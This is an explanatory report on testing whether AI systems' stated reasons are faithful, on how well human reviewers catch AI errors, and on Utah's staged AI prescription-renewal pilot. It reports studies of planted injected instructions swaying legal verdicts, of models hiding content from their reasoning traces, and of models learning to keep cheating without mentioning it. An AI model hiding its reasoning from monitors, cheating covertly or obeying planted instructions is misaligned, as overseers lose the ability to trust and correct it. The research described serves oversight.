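In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model listed up to five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of these removals changed the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome disorder, in a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features, which the model had listed first among its reasons, did not. In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the words that each reasoning step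 had quoted from the question, which made a difference for only about 10% of the steps.

Those figures are less damning than they look, because a sound diagnosis usually has more support than it needs. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would keep the diagnosis if the cough disappeared, but she wasn't wrong to cite the cough. In Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a cited concept changed the answer about 21% of the time when the model had been right and 40% when it had been wrong. They suspect that the models reach many right answers by shortcuts, but it could equally be that right answers tend to have several good reasons behind them.

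The other difficulty is noise. Bolla and colleagues also reworded each question without changing its content, and this alone changed the answer between 10% and 51% of the time, depending on the model. For three of the six models, harmless rewording moved the answer at least as often as removing a cited reason did. (One of three rewordings gave the newborn a different diagnosis.)

Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a step turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong. They take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. However, ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers, and removing a step slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

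A better test replaces a fact with its opposite, removes related facts together, and compares the results with the effect of simply rewording the case. For the refused renewal, the tester would change the blood pressure from 96/58 to 126/80, delete the dizziness in a separate run, and then do both. If the system still refuses after both changes, neither the low blood pressure nor the dizziness was necessary for the refusal, and the tester should look at the refill date.

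### Swapping the law under a legal answer

In law, the cited reason is often a statute, a treaty article or an earlier case, so a tester can keep the facts the same and change the authority. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) gives the example of prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters. A model might find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It should probably find no violation when asked about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

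The researchers tested seven open models, all smaller than the leading commercial ones, on four sets of legal tasks. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of answers. Swapping the authority changed the verdict much less reliably, 30% to 77% of the time on human rights and US Supreme Court material and 43% to 50% on contracts. When the researchers replaced the name of a cited American case with "Doe v. Roe", the answer changed at most 22% of the time.

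The "Doe v. Roe" figure is the weakest evidence, because the rest of the extract may have contained everything the model needed. The other figures are also ambiguous, since two articles can properly lead to the same verdict. A cleaner comparison uses only cases where the two articles require different verdicts. There were 12 such contract cases for each model, and the models changed their verdicts in only 50% to 67% of them. But a model that doesn't change its verdict has got one of the two answers wrong, so this comparison can't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from mistakes in applying the law.

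The cited authority did have some influence. In the human rights cases, rewording the question changed between 14% and 23% of verdicts, while swapping the article changed between 31% and 59%. These ranges are rough because each test used about 30 cases per model.

Sadhu and colleagues also hid a fake court registry note in the case facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models did so 73% to 96% of the time. Half the cases were real violations, so a better measure is how often the note changed the model's verdict, which was 19% to 41% of the time. This is a risk for a debt-recovery firm, because some of the documents its software reads come from the person it is trying to sue.

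A solicitor can run a simple version of this test in a few minutes. If the software cites the Limitation Act and concludes that a claim is in time, she can move the invoice date back from five years ago to seven. An ordinary contract claim with no part payment should now fail. If the answer doesn't change, the software's conclusion didn't depend on the Act it cited.

### Checking the sources

It is easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether a stated reason was the real one, because anyone can open the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Links mostly help with the first question. A 2009 guideline might fully support a claim and still be a poor basis for treating a patient today.

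The checker breaks the answer into separate claims, opens the source for each and looks for the passage that supports it. In *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted citations into four groups: real sources that contained the information, real sources that didn't, links that led to the information but not to the named source, and complete inventions.

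Invented references got the early attention, especially once judges began finding them in court papers. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, a 2024 study of prostate cancer advice, only two of 30 references were invented. The answers to four questions also had citations that didn't directly support the text.

Weak support has turned out to be the larger problem. SourceCheckup, an automated checker described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, compared medical answers from seven models with the sources they cited. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one claim without full support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were not fully supported. Those models are now old and current products may do much better, so a hospital needs new figures for the product it is buying.

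The test should count how many answers are fully supported by sources, as well as how many single claims are. If sources support 95% of claims and each answer contains ten claims, about 60% of answers will be fully supported, assuming the errors fall at random.

This work is slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, assessing and fact-checking the models' answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. A clinic can't do that for every renewal, but it could check a random sample each month. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes another approach, in which software splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against retrieved documents. The clinic would have to compare the software's results with those of human checkers before trusting the software.

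Even a perfect score leaves open whether the sources influenced the decision.

### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

Much of the hope for supervising these systems rests on the reasoning trace, which is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the institute's technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

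*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's measurements of how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of a trace when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instruction and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

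An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without writing out their steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

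*Monitoring Monitorability*, however, found that leading models from before Astra were generally though not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. It also found that reading the trace caught more misbehaviour than watching actions alone. But OpenAI's own documentation for Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's trace reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' traces did about theirs.

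None of these studies measured prescription renewals or debt claims, but deciding whether to renew a blood pressure tablet probably takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem, so a leading model may not need a trace to do it. A deployer can roughly check this by telling the model to answer without writing a trace, then comparing those answers with the ones it gives after writing one. If they nearly always match, the model didn't need the trace to reach them. The trace could still be accurate, but the deployer would have no particular reason to think so.

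### Three remedies and what they cost

Developers can try to make a system's stated reasons more trustworthy in the first place. Each of the main methods covers a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What people can inspect | Cost in coverage | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correct steps | Whether each written step is sound | Needs tasks where experts can mark the steps | No fall in the examples below, but the model may learn to write for the marker |
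| Use only retrieved sources | The passage behind each claim | Many questions go unanswered | Repeats faults in the sources and can still misread them |
| Encode the rules | Every inference after the facts go in | Only rules with definite terms | Exact if the encoding is right, but wrong facts give wrong answers |

Ordinary training by reward scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as good reasoning. Step-level training also scores the steps. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems. A scoring model trained on those marks picked out a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers alone. The marking took a lot of labour, and steps are easier to judge in maths than in medicine, where two good doctors can disagree about whether a step in a diagnosis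 is sound.

A correct reasoning step may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *JPO* (2026) reports this problem in training a model to predict the outcomes of criminal cases. The sample reasoning came from another model that could see the real judgment, and in early attempts it argued backwards from the result. After the researchers made it reason forwards from the facts, the trained model predicted sentences better. It also responded better when lawyers edited a decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in 500 test cases. This second result is the right kind of evidence because it shows that the answer changes when the facts change.

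Sadhu and colleagues also tested a model built for legal reasoning, which they had to reconstruct from published parts. Its verdicts depended no more on the cited authority than the general models' verdicts did. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its trace could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it; rewarding traces for looking good carries the same risk.

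If a system can use only sources retrieved from a library, a doctor or solicitor can check its answers against those sources, but the system can't answer questions the library doesn't cover. In Stanford's test of legal research tools, the Thomson Reuters product that drew only on the company's own practice guides gave no answer or an incomplete one to more than 60% of the questions, and it still made some false or unsupported statements. A developer can let the model fill gaps from its training, but then nobody can tell which parts of the answer came from the library.

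Encoding the rules goes furthest. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for statutes in which each paragraph of the law has its own matching piece of code, so a lawyer can check the two side by side. It follows the way statutes are drafted, with a general rule first and then exceptions that override it. In plain words, the limitation check for the plumber's debt would look something like this:

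The claim generally expires six years after the debt fell due, or twelve years if the debt arises under a deed. If the customer pays part of the debt before the claim expires, the period restarts from that payment.

When the software refuses a claim, it can list the rule it applied and the dates it used. That list is a faithful explanation because the same code produced the refusal. Mistakes also become easier to find, and Catala's designers discovered a bug in the official software when they encoded the French family benefits.

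The drawback is that this method covers fewer cases. Six years is a definite period, but much of law depends on words like "reasonable", and much of medicine on whether a patient looks ill. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled a set of contract questions according to whether each conclusion followed strictly from the text. A substantial share of the legally sound conclusions did not, because they relied on unwritten assumptions. A strict program would reject those conclusions unless somebody first supplied the missing assumptions.

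The same study compared three ways of answering: a language model alone, a language model that worked through formal logic itself, and a separate program that checked the logic mechanically. The model doing its own logic scored highest, but the researchers found its formal steps were not reliably faithful. A developer who wants guaranteed faithfulness has to let the separate program draw the conclusion, and may have to accept a lower score.

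Even then, a language model usually supplies the facts. If it reads a £200 transfer as part payment of the plumber's invoice when the customer was paying for another job, the system will apply the encoded rule correctly but wrongly restart the six years. The tests with changed facts and planted hints are still worth running on the model's reading of the facts, where the tester can compare its answer with the bank statement.

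## Designing human review that catches errors

An AI system's written reasons may not be its real ones, so most deployers also have a person check its output. Like a screening test, human review misses some errors and wrongly flags some correct answers. Deployers can measure how often each happens, and a hospital that has measured neither doesn't know how well its review works.

### What gets past a reviewer

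If an AI decides 10,000 prescription renewals and gets 2% wrong, 200 patients are affected. A doctor who checks every decision before it takes effect and catches 60% of the errors will stop 120 of them. The other 80 patients (0.8% of the total) still get the wrong decision.

Now suppose she checks only a random 5% of cases afterwards. Those 500 cases contain about ten errors, and she finds six, equal to 0.06% of all cases. She may be able to correct the six she found, but all 200 wrong decisions have already taken effect.

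The table adds two more designs. In one, a second doctor reviews each case without seeing the first doctor's opinion, and either doctor can stop it. In the other, fixed triggers pick out a tenth of the cases, which contain half the errors. All the figures are assumptions.

| Design | Cases read | Errors stopped in time | Errors found later | Errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
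| One doctor checks every case first | 10,000 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Two doctors check every case first | 20,000 | 168 | 0 | 32 |
| Triggers send some cases to a doctor first | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 140 |
| One doctor checks a 5% sample afterwards | 500 | 0 | 6 | 194 |

With good triggers, the doctor stops one error for every 17 cases she reads, compared with one in 83 when she reads everything. The sample catches few errors, but it also provides an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. She finds six errors in 500 cases, or 1.2%, and correcting for the 40% she misses gives 2%. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.4%. A sample this size would reveal a large rise in the error rate, but probably not a small one.

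Retrospective review can still prevent harm if it is quick. A doctor who reviews a prescription the next morning can phone the patient before she has taken more than a tablet or two. But if the plumber's software files a claim against the wrong company the day before the limitation period ends, a solicitor who notices a week later may be too late.

The assumed 60% may be too high. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 (22%). In 93, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

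Automation bias explains only a few of those 93. In 81 of them, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Across all the readings, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help. The software and the pathologist checking it got many of the same samples wrong. This casts doubt on the two-doctor row in the table, which assumes that the second doctor is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

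### Why a better AI is harder to review

Suppose the developer cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%. A doctor who checks 100 renewals a day now sees one error a week instead of two a day. People are bad at looking for things they seldom find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a patient's notes is a different task, but the doctor also sees long runs of cases with nothing wrong. The remaining errors are also likely to be more plausible, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

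False alarms also matter more. If the doctor overrules 1% of the AI's correct decisions, she stops 120 errors and adds 98 at the old error rate, but stops 12 and adds about 100 at the new one. On these assumptions, her review adds more errors than it stops once the AI is wrong in fewer than about 1.6% of cases.

That sum weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. An unnecessary referral may require a phone call, while a wrong renewal could damage someone's kidneys. A clinic can therefore let the reviewer stop a renewal on her own authority but require her to speak to the patient before she reverses a refusal.

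Patients are still better off with the more accurate AI. Even if the doctor's catch rate fell to 40%, only 12 wrong decisions in 10,000 would get through, compared with 80 before. But she would contribute much less to that result, and the clinic could easily credit her for it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers test for automation bias by giving professionals deliberately wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A real product that was wrong 30% of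 the time would probably soon lose its users' trust, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad suggestions, not how often they would encounter them.

Training doesn't stop reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

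The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

Explanations don't reliably help either. In a 2023 JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians judged written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time unaided. Some then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model (one version predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older), and accuracy fell to 61.7%. Others also saw heat maps of the X-ray, which often highlighted irrelevant areas and so could have alerted them to the fault. Accuracy with the heat maps was 63.9%, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that the improvement was not statistically significant.

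Language models can cite sources, which are easier to check than heat maps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer exam-style questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, rated whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

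In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so doctors who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether a claim appears in the source can give up a correct answer, so she also has to check whether the source applies to this patient.

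One trial in ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and found that a classifier could barely tell them apart. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the trial didn't test whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### Arranging the reviewer's work

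A doctor who decides before she sees the AI's answer provides an independent check, but she also does all the work the software was meant to save. Seeing the answer first is quicker but exposes her to its influence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so seeing the AI's answer first isn't always harmful. A clinic could hide the answer in, say, one in 20 cases, chosen at random, to keep measuring how its doctors decide on their own.

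*Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient, which a doctor later edits and approves. In 60 simulated cases, AMIE gathered information and proposed plans better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same restriction. The reviewing doctors also made better decisions when they worked from AMIE's drafts than from the clinicians'. Overseeing AMIE took doctors less time than holding the consultations themselves had taken in earlier work.

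The clinicians in the comparison weren't used to working this way, which probably hurt their performance. The researchers also didn't plant errors in AMIE's drafts, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors would catch them. The doctor reads a finished draft before forming a view, the same condition under which the radiologists made mistakes.

A second reviewer helps most when she works separately from the first and knows different things. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. A second doctor who can see the first one's approval may therefore follow it. For prescription renewals, a pharmacist is likely to be a better second reviewer than another doctor, because she would tend to miss different things.

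In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 cases (7%), and from a wrong judgement to its correct one in 29. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their errors larger.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Showing reviewers the blood pressure reading, its date and the relevant rule on one screen might therefore help as much as giving them another minute per case.

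Where possible, facts outside the model should trigger escalation, because a model's output can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. For a prescription renewal, these facts might include a possible pregnancy, a missing kidney test or a low reading. For a debt, they might include a deed, a part payment, an insolvent customer or a limitation date less than a month away.

Ratings from other models can also warn reviewers of possible errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than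 the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in a clinic. Other models are well placed to detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may share ChatGPT's own mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

Planting errors in the reviewers' queue is the most useful thing a deployer can do. For example, the deployer could add 100 old cases with known mistakes over a few months, and withdraw each one before anybody acts on it. If the reviewers catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to the scans. Planted cases also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert.

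Without such a test, the deployer has to look for indirect signs that review has become a formality, such as approvals that take a few seconds each or arrive in a burst at the end of the shift, or weeks in which nobody overrules the software. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that one reason this happens is that agreeing with the AI can feel safer, since a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend herself. A clinic that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval makes this worse.

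### The missing trials of lawyers

No comparable trial appears to have given practising lawyers deliberately wrong AI advice to see how much of it they catch. The closest evidence is an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which law students handed in more invented material when they worked with o1-preview. Court filings that cite made-up cases show that lawyers' reviews sometimes fail, but the miss rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many made-up cases lawyers removed before filing.

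The medical results may apply only partly to law. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, and her professional duties already require her to verify what she files. Deciding whether the case supports the argument takes much longer, and the finding about hard-to-verify output suggests that review is more likely to fail at this step. A law firm could run the test on 50 of its closed files, changing a limitation date in some and replacing a sound authority with a real but irrelevant one in others.

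### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the job without the AI. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade is a Polish colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, four centres began using software in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during examinations, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

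This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which matter most, hardly changed.

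The Polish team accepted some of this, describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as definitive, in their reply to letters that included one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues had suggested that doctors redirect their attention when software takes over a task, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse.

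A larger study from Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then fell to 36.3%, but their before and after rates were about equal once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

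Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Even so, the margins of error are consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven. As a remedy, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI switched off. These require few resources and also show the hospital how well its reviewers work alone.

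### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

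Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must generally confirm a match from remote biometric identification. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The doctors in the 2025 trial had been taught about AI's weaknesses and still followed its errors, so a deployer that only warns its staff about automation bias has done little to prevent it. Article 14's duties aren't yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026.

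The FDA distinguishes two kinds of automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The trials above mostly measured the first, but a renewal system that overlooks a pregnancy would cause the second. When the agency decides whether a doctor can really review a recommendation, it considers both urgency and how automated the software is.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. Better evidence now supports the general concern, but the tumour-cell study only partly supports the agency's view on urgency, since time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent.

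The FDA also relies on human review more than it tests whether that review works. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists products that may escape enforcement. These include draft reports and treatment plans that a professional should review, revise and finalise, but developers don't have to show how many wrong drafts professionals catch.

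### Should a person review every decision?

The case for having a person review an AI's conclusion before it is used is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, because only prior review stops the mistake from reaching the patient or the court. A reviewer may also have information that the software never received, for example that the patient's husband has just died and she isn't eating. Review can also change results on a large scale, as it did when clinicians checked the AI's decisions in the Medicare trial in Texas.

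In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He also finds that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame from the organisation that chose the system to the employee overseeing it. He would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

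Trials of diagnosis give his side some support, since it is hard to justify paying for a doctor if adding one doesn't improve the AI's answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* cites two later trials in which doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

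Supporters of review can fairly object that written cases remove the doctor's main advantage, because everyone works from the same facts and nobody can examine or question the patient. They can also object that the doctors in these trials used the AI as an adviser, so their average scores don't show how many dangerous errors they would catch as its reviewers. These objections apply less to a doctor who approves renewals from a screen and never speaks to the patient, because her position is much like that of the doctors in the trials.

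Completing 10,000 reviews takes 333 hours at two minutes each and 56 hours at 20 seconds each, but nobody can check a dose against a kidney test in 20 seconds. Supporters of review want to give reviewers enough time. Opponents reply that this would use up the savings that made the software attractive.

A deployer can settle much of this for its own system by planting errors and measuring how many its doctors catch. If they catch 60%, ending prior review would let through another 120 wrong decisions in every 10,000, and anyone proposing that should have to explain what else will stop them. (Utah's prescription trial plans to move from prior to retrospective review in stages.) If the doctors catch only 10%, the clinic is paying for review that misses most errors, and better triggers for review would probably protect more patients for the same money.

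## Granting clinical authority in stages: the Utah prescription pilots

Utah is taking doctors out of routine prescription renewals in steps, and each step is supposed to depend on how the software performed in the previous one. The state does this through regulatory mitigation agreements. Under a 2024 law, these agreements let the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend specific state rules for one company's product for a limited time, if the agency that enforces those rules also signs. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines Utah's doctors.

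Doctronic's contract is online as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the title, all three parties signed it, on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The contract's 12-month term began with the signatures, so more than five weeks of it had passed before the first patient used the service.

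### What the state agreed not to enforce

The contract's main clause lets Doctronic's software authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription. That would normally count as practising without a licence, so the Division promised not to act against the company as long as it keeps to the contract. If the software follows the agreed steps, the Division also treats some duties of telehealth providers as met, such as documenting the patient's history and symptoms. Federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue stay in force, and the Office can end the contract at any time for any reason.

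Two less prominent terms affect who answers for a mistake. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed prescriber, so once prior review ends, prescribers' names will appear on prescriptions they have never read. The Division, which licenses prescribers, agreed not to discipline them for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if they only lent their name in reliance on the software and had no direct contact with the patient or another health professional.

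This is somewhat fair, since the named doctor decided nothing. But she loses the protection if she phones the patient or takes a call from the pharmacist, which gives her a reason to avoid both. The patient can still sue, but neither the company nor the doctor faces the threat of professional discipline. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state tells the public that the licensing standards for these professionals "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the clause.

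The other term exempts the software from the telehealth duty to create and keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but auditors can inspect that log without the patient's next doctor having a record to read. If the Utah patient mentions dizziness to the chatbot, her family doctor may learn only that a pharmacy dispensed more tablets. The patient may still be able to request the company's data about her under federal privacy law.

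### The drugs and the patient's path

The contract lists 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. They include vitamin E, apixaban (a blood thinner) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms). The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. The list rarely gives a drug's form and never its strength. It includes ketorolac, a painkiller. The American label for ketorolac tablets warns against using them for more than five days, but the system renews drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The entry may refer to ketorolac eye drops, but the list doesn't make this clear.

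Under the contract, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient learns that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state.
2. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
3. The software matches the name on the label to hers and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
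4. It asks about her dose, why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and whether she has had the recommended blood tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers her to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can take it up with a Doctronic doctor.

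Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that patients paid a $4 fee in January and had to upload a selfie with their identity document.

The software may not start a drug or change a dose. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the contract doesn't specify how many. Early in the process, if the software can't identify the patient or read her label, she gets an email address for technical support, but a patient who has almost run out of tablets needs a doctor or pharmacist more.

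### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Cases, as signed | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts disagree about the first row. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from an American law firm, describes prior review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed contract settles the point: Schedule B, which contains Doctronic's safety protocol, refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", so the count was 250 in all. (Fierce Healthcare described Phase Two as a 10% sample, but under Schedule B doctors review every case in it.)

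The state has since begun counting prescriptions separately for each group of medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a group now advances once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in it. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the contract, Phase One now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions. One patient on three drugs can account for three prescriptions, but this is still a much larger test than the one in the contract the parties signed.

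Neither version includes a pass mark. The contract lists measures for Phase One, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with doctors and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault, but it sets no figure for any of them. Doctronic needs the Office's approval to enter Phase Two, so reaching the count isn't enough, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell what result would stop it from advancing.

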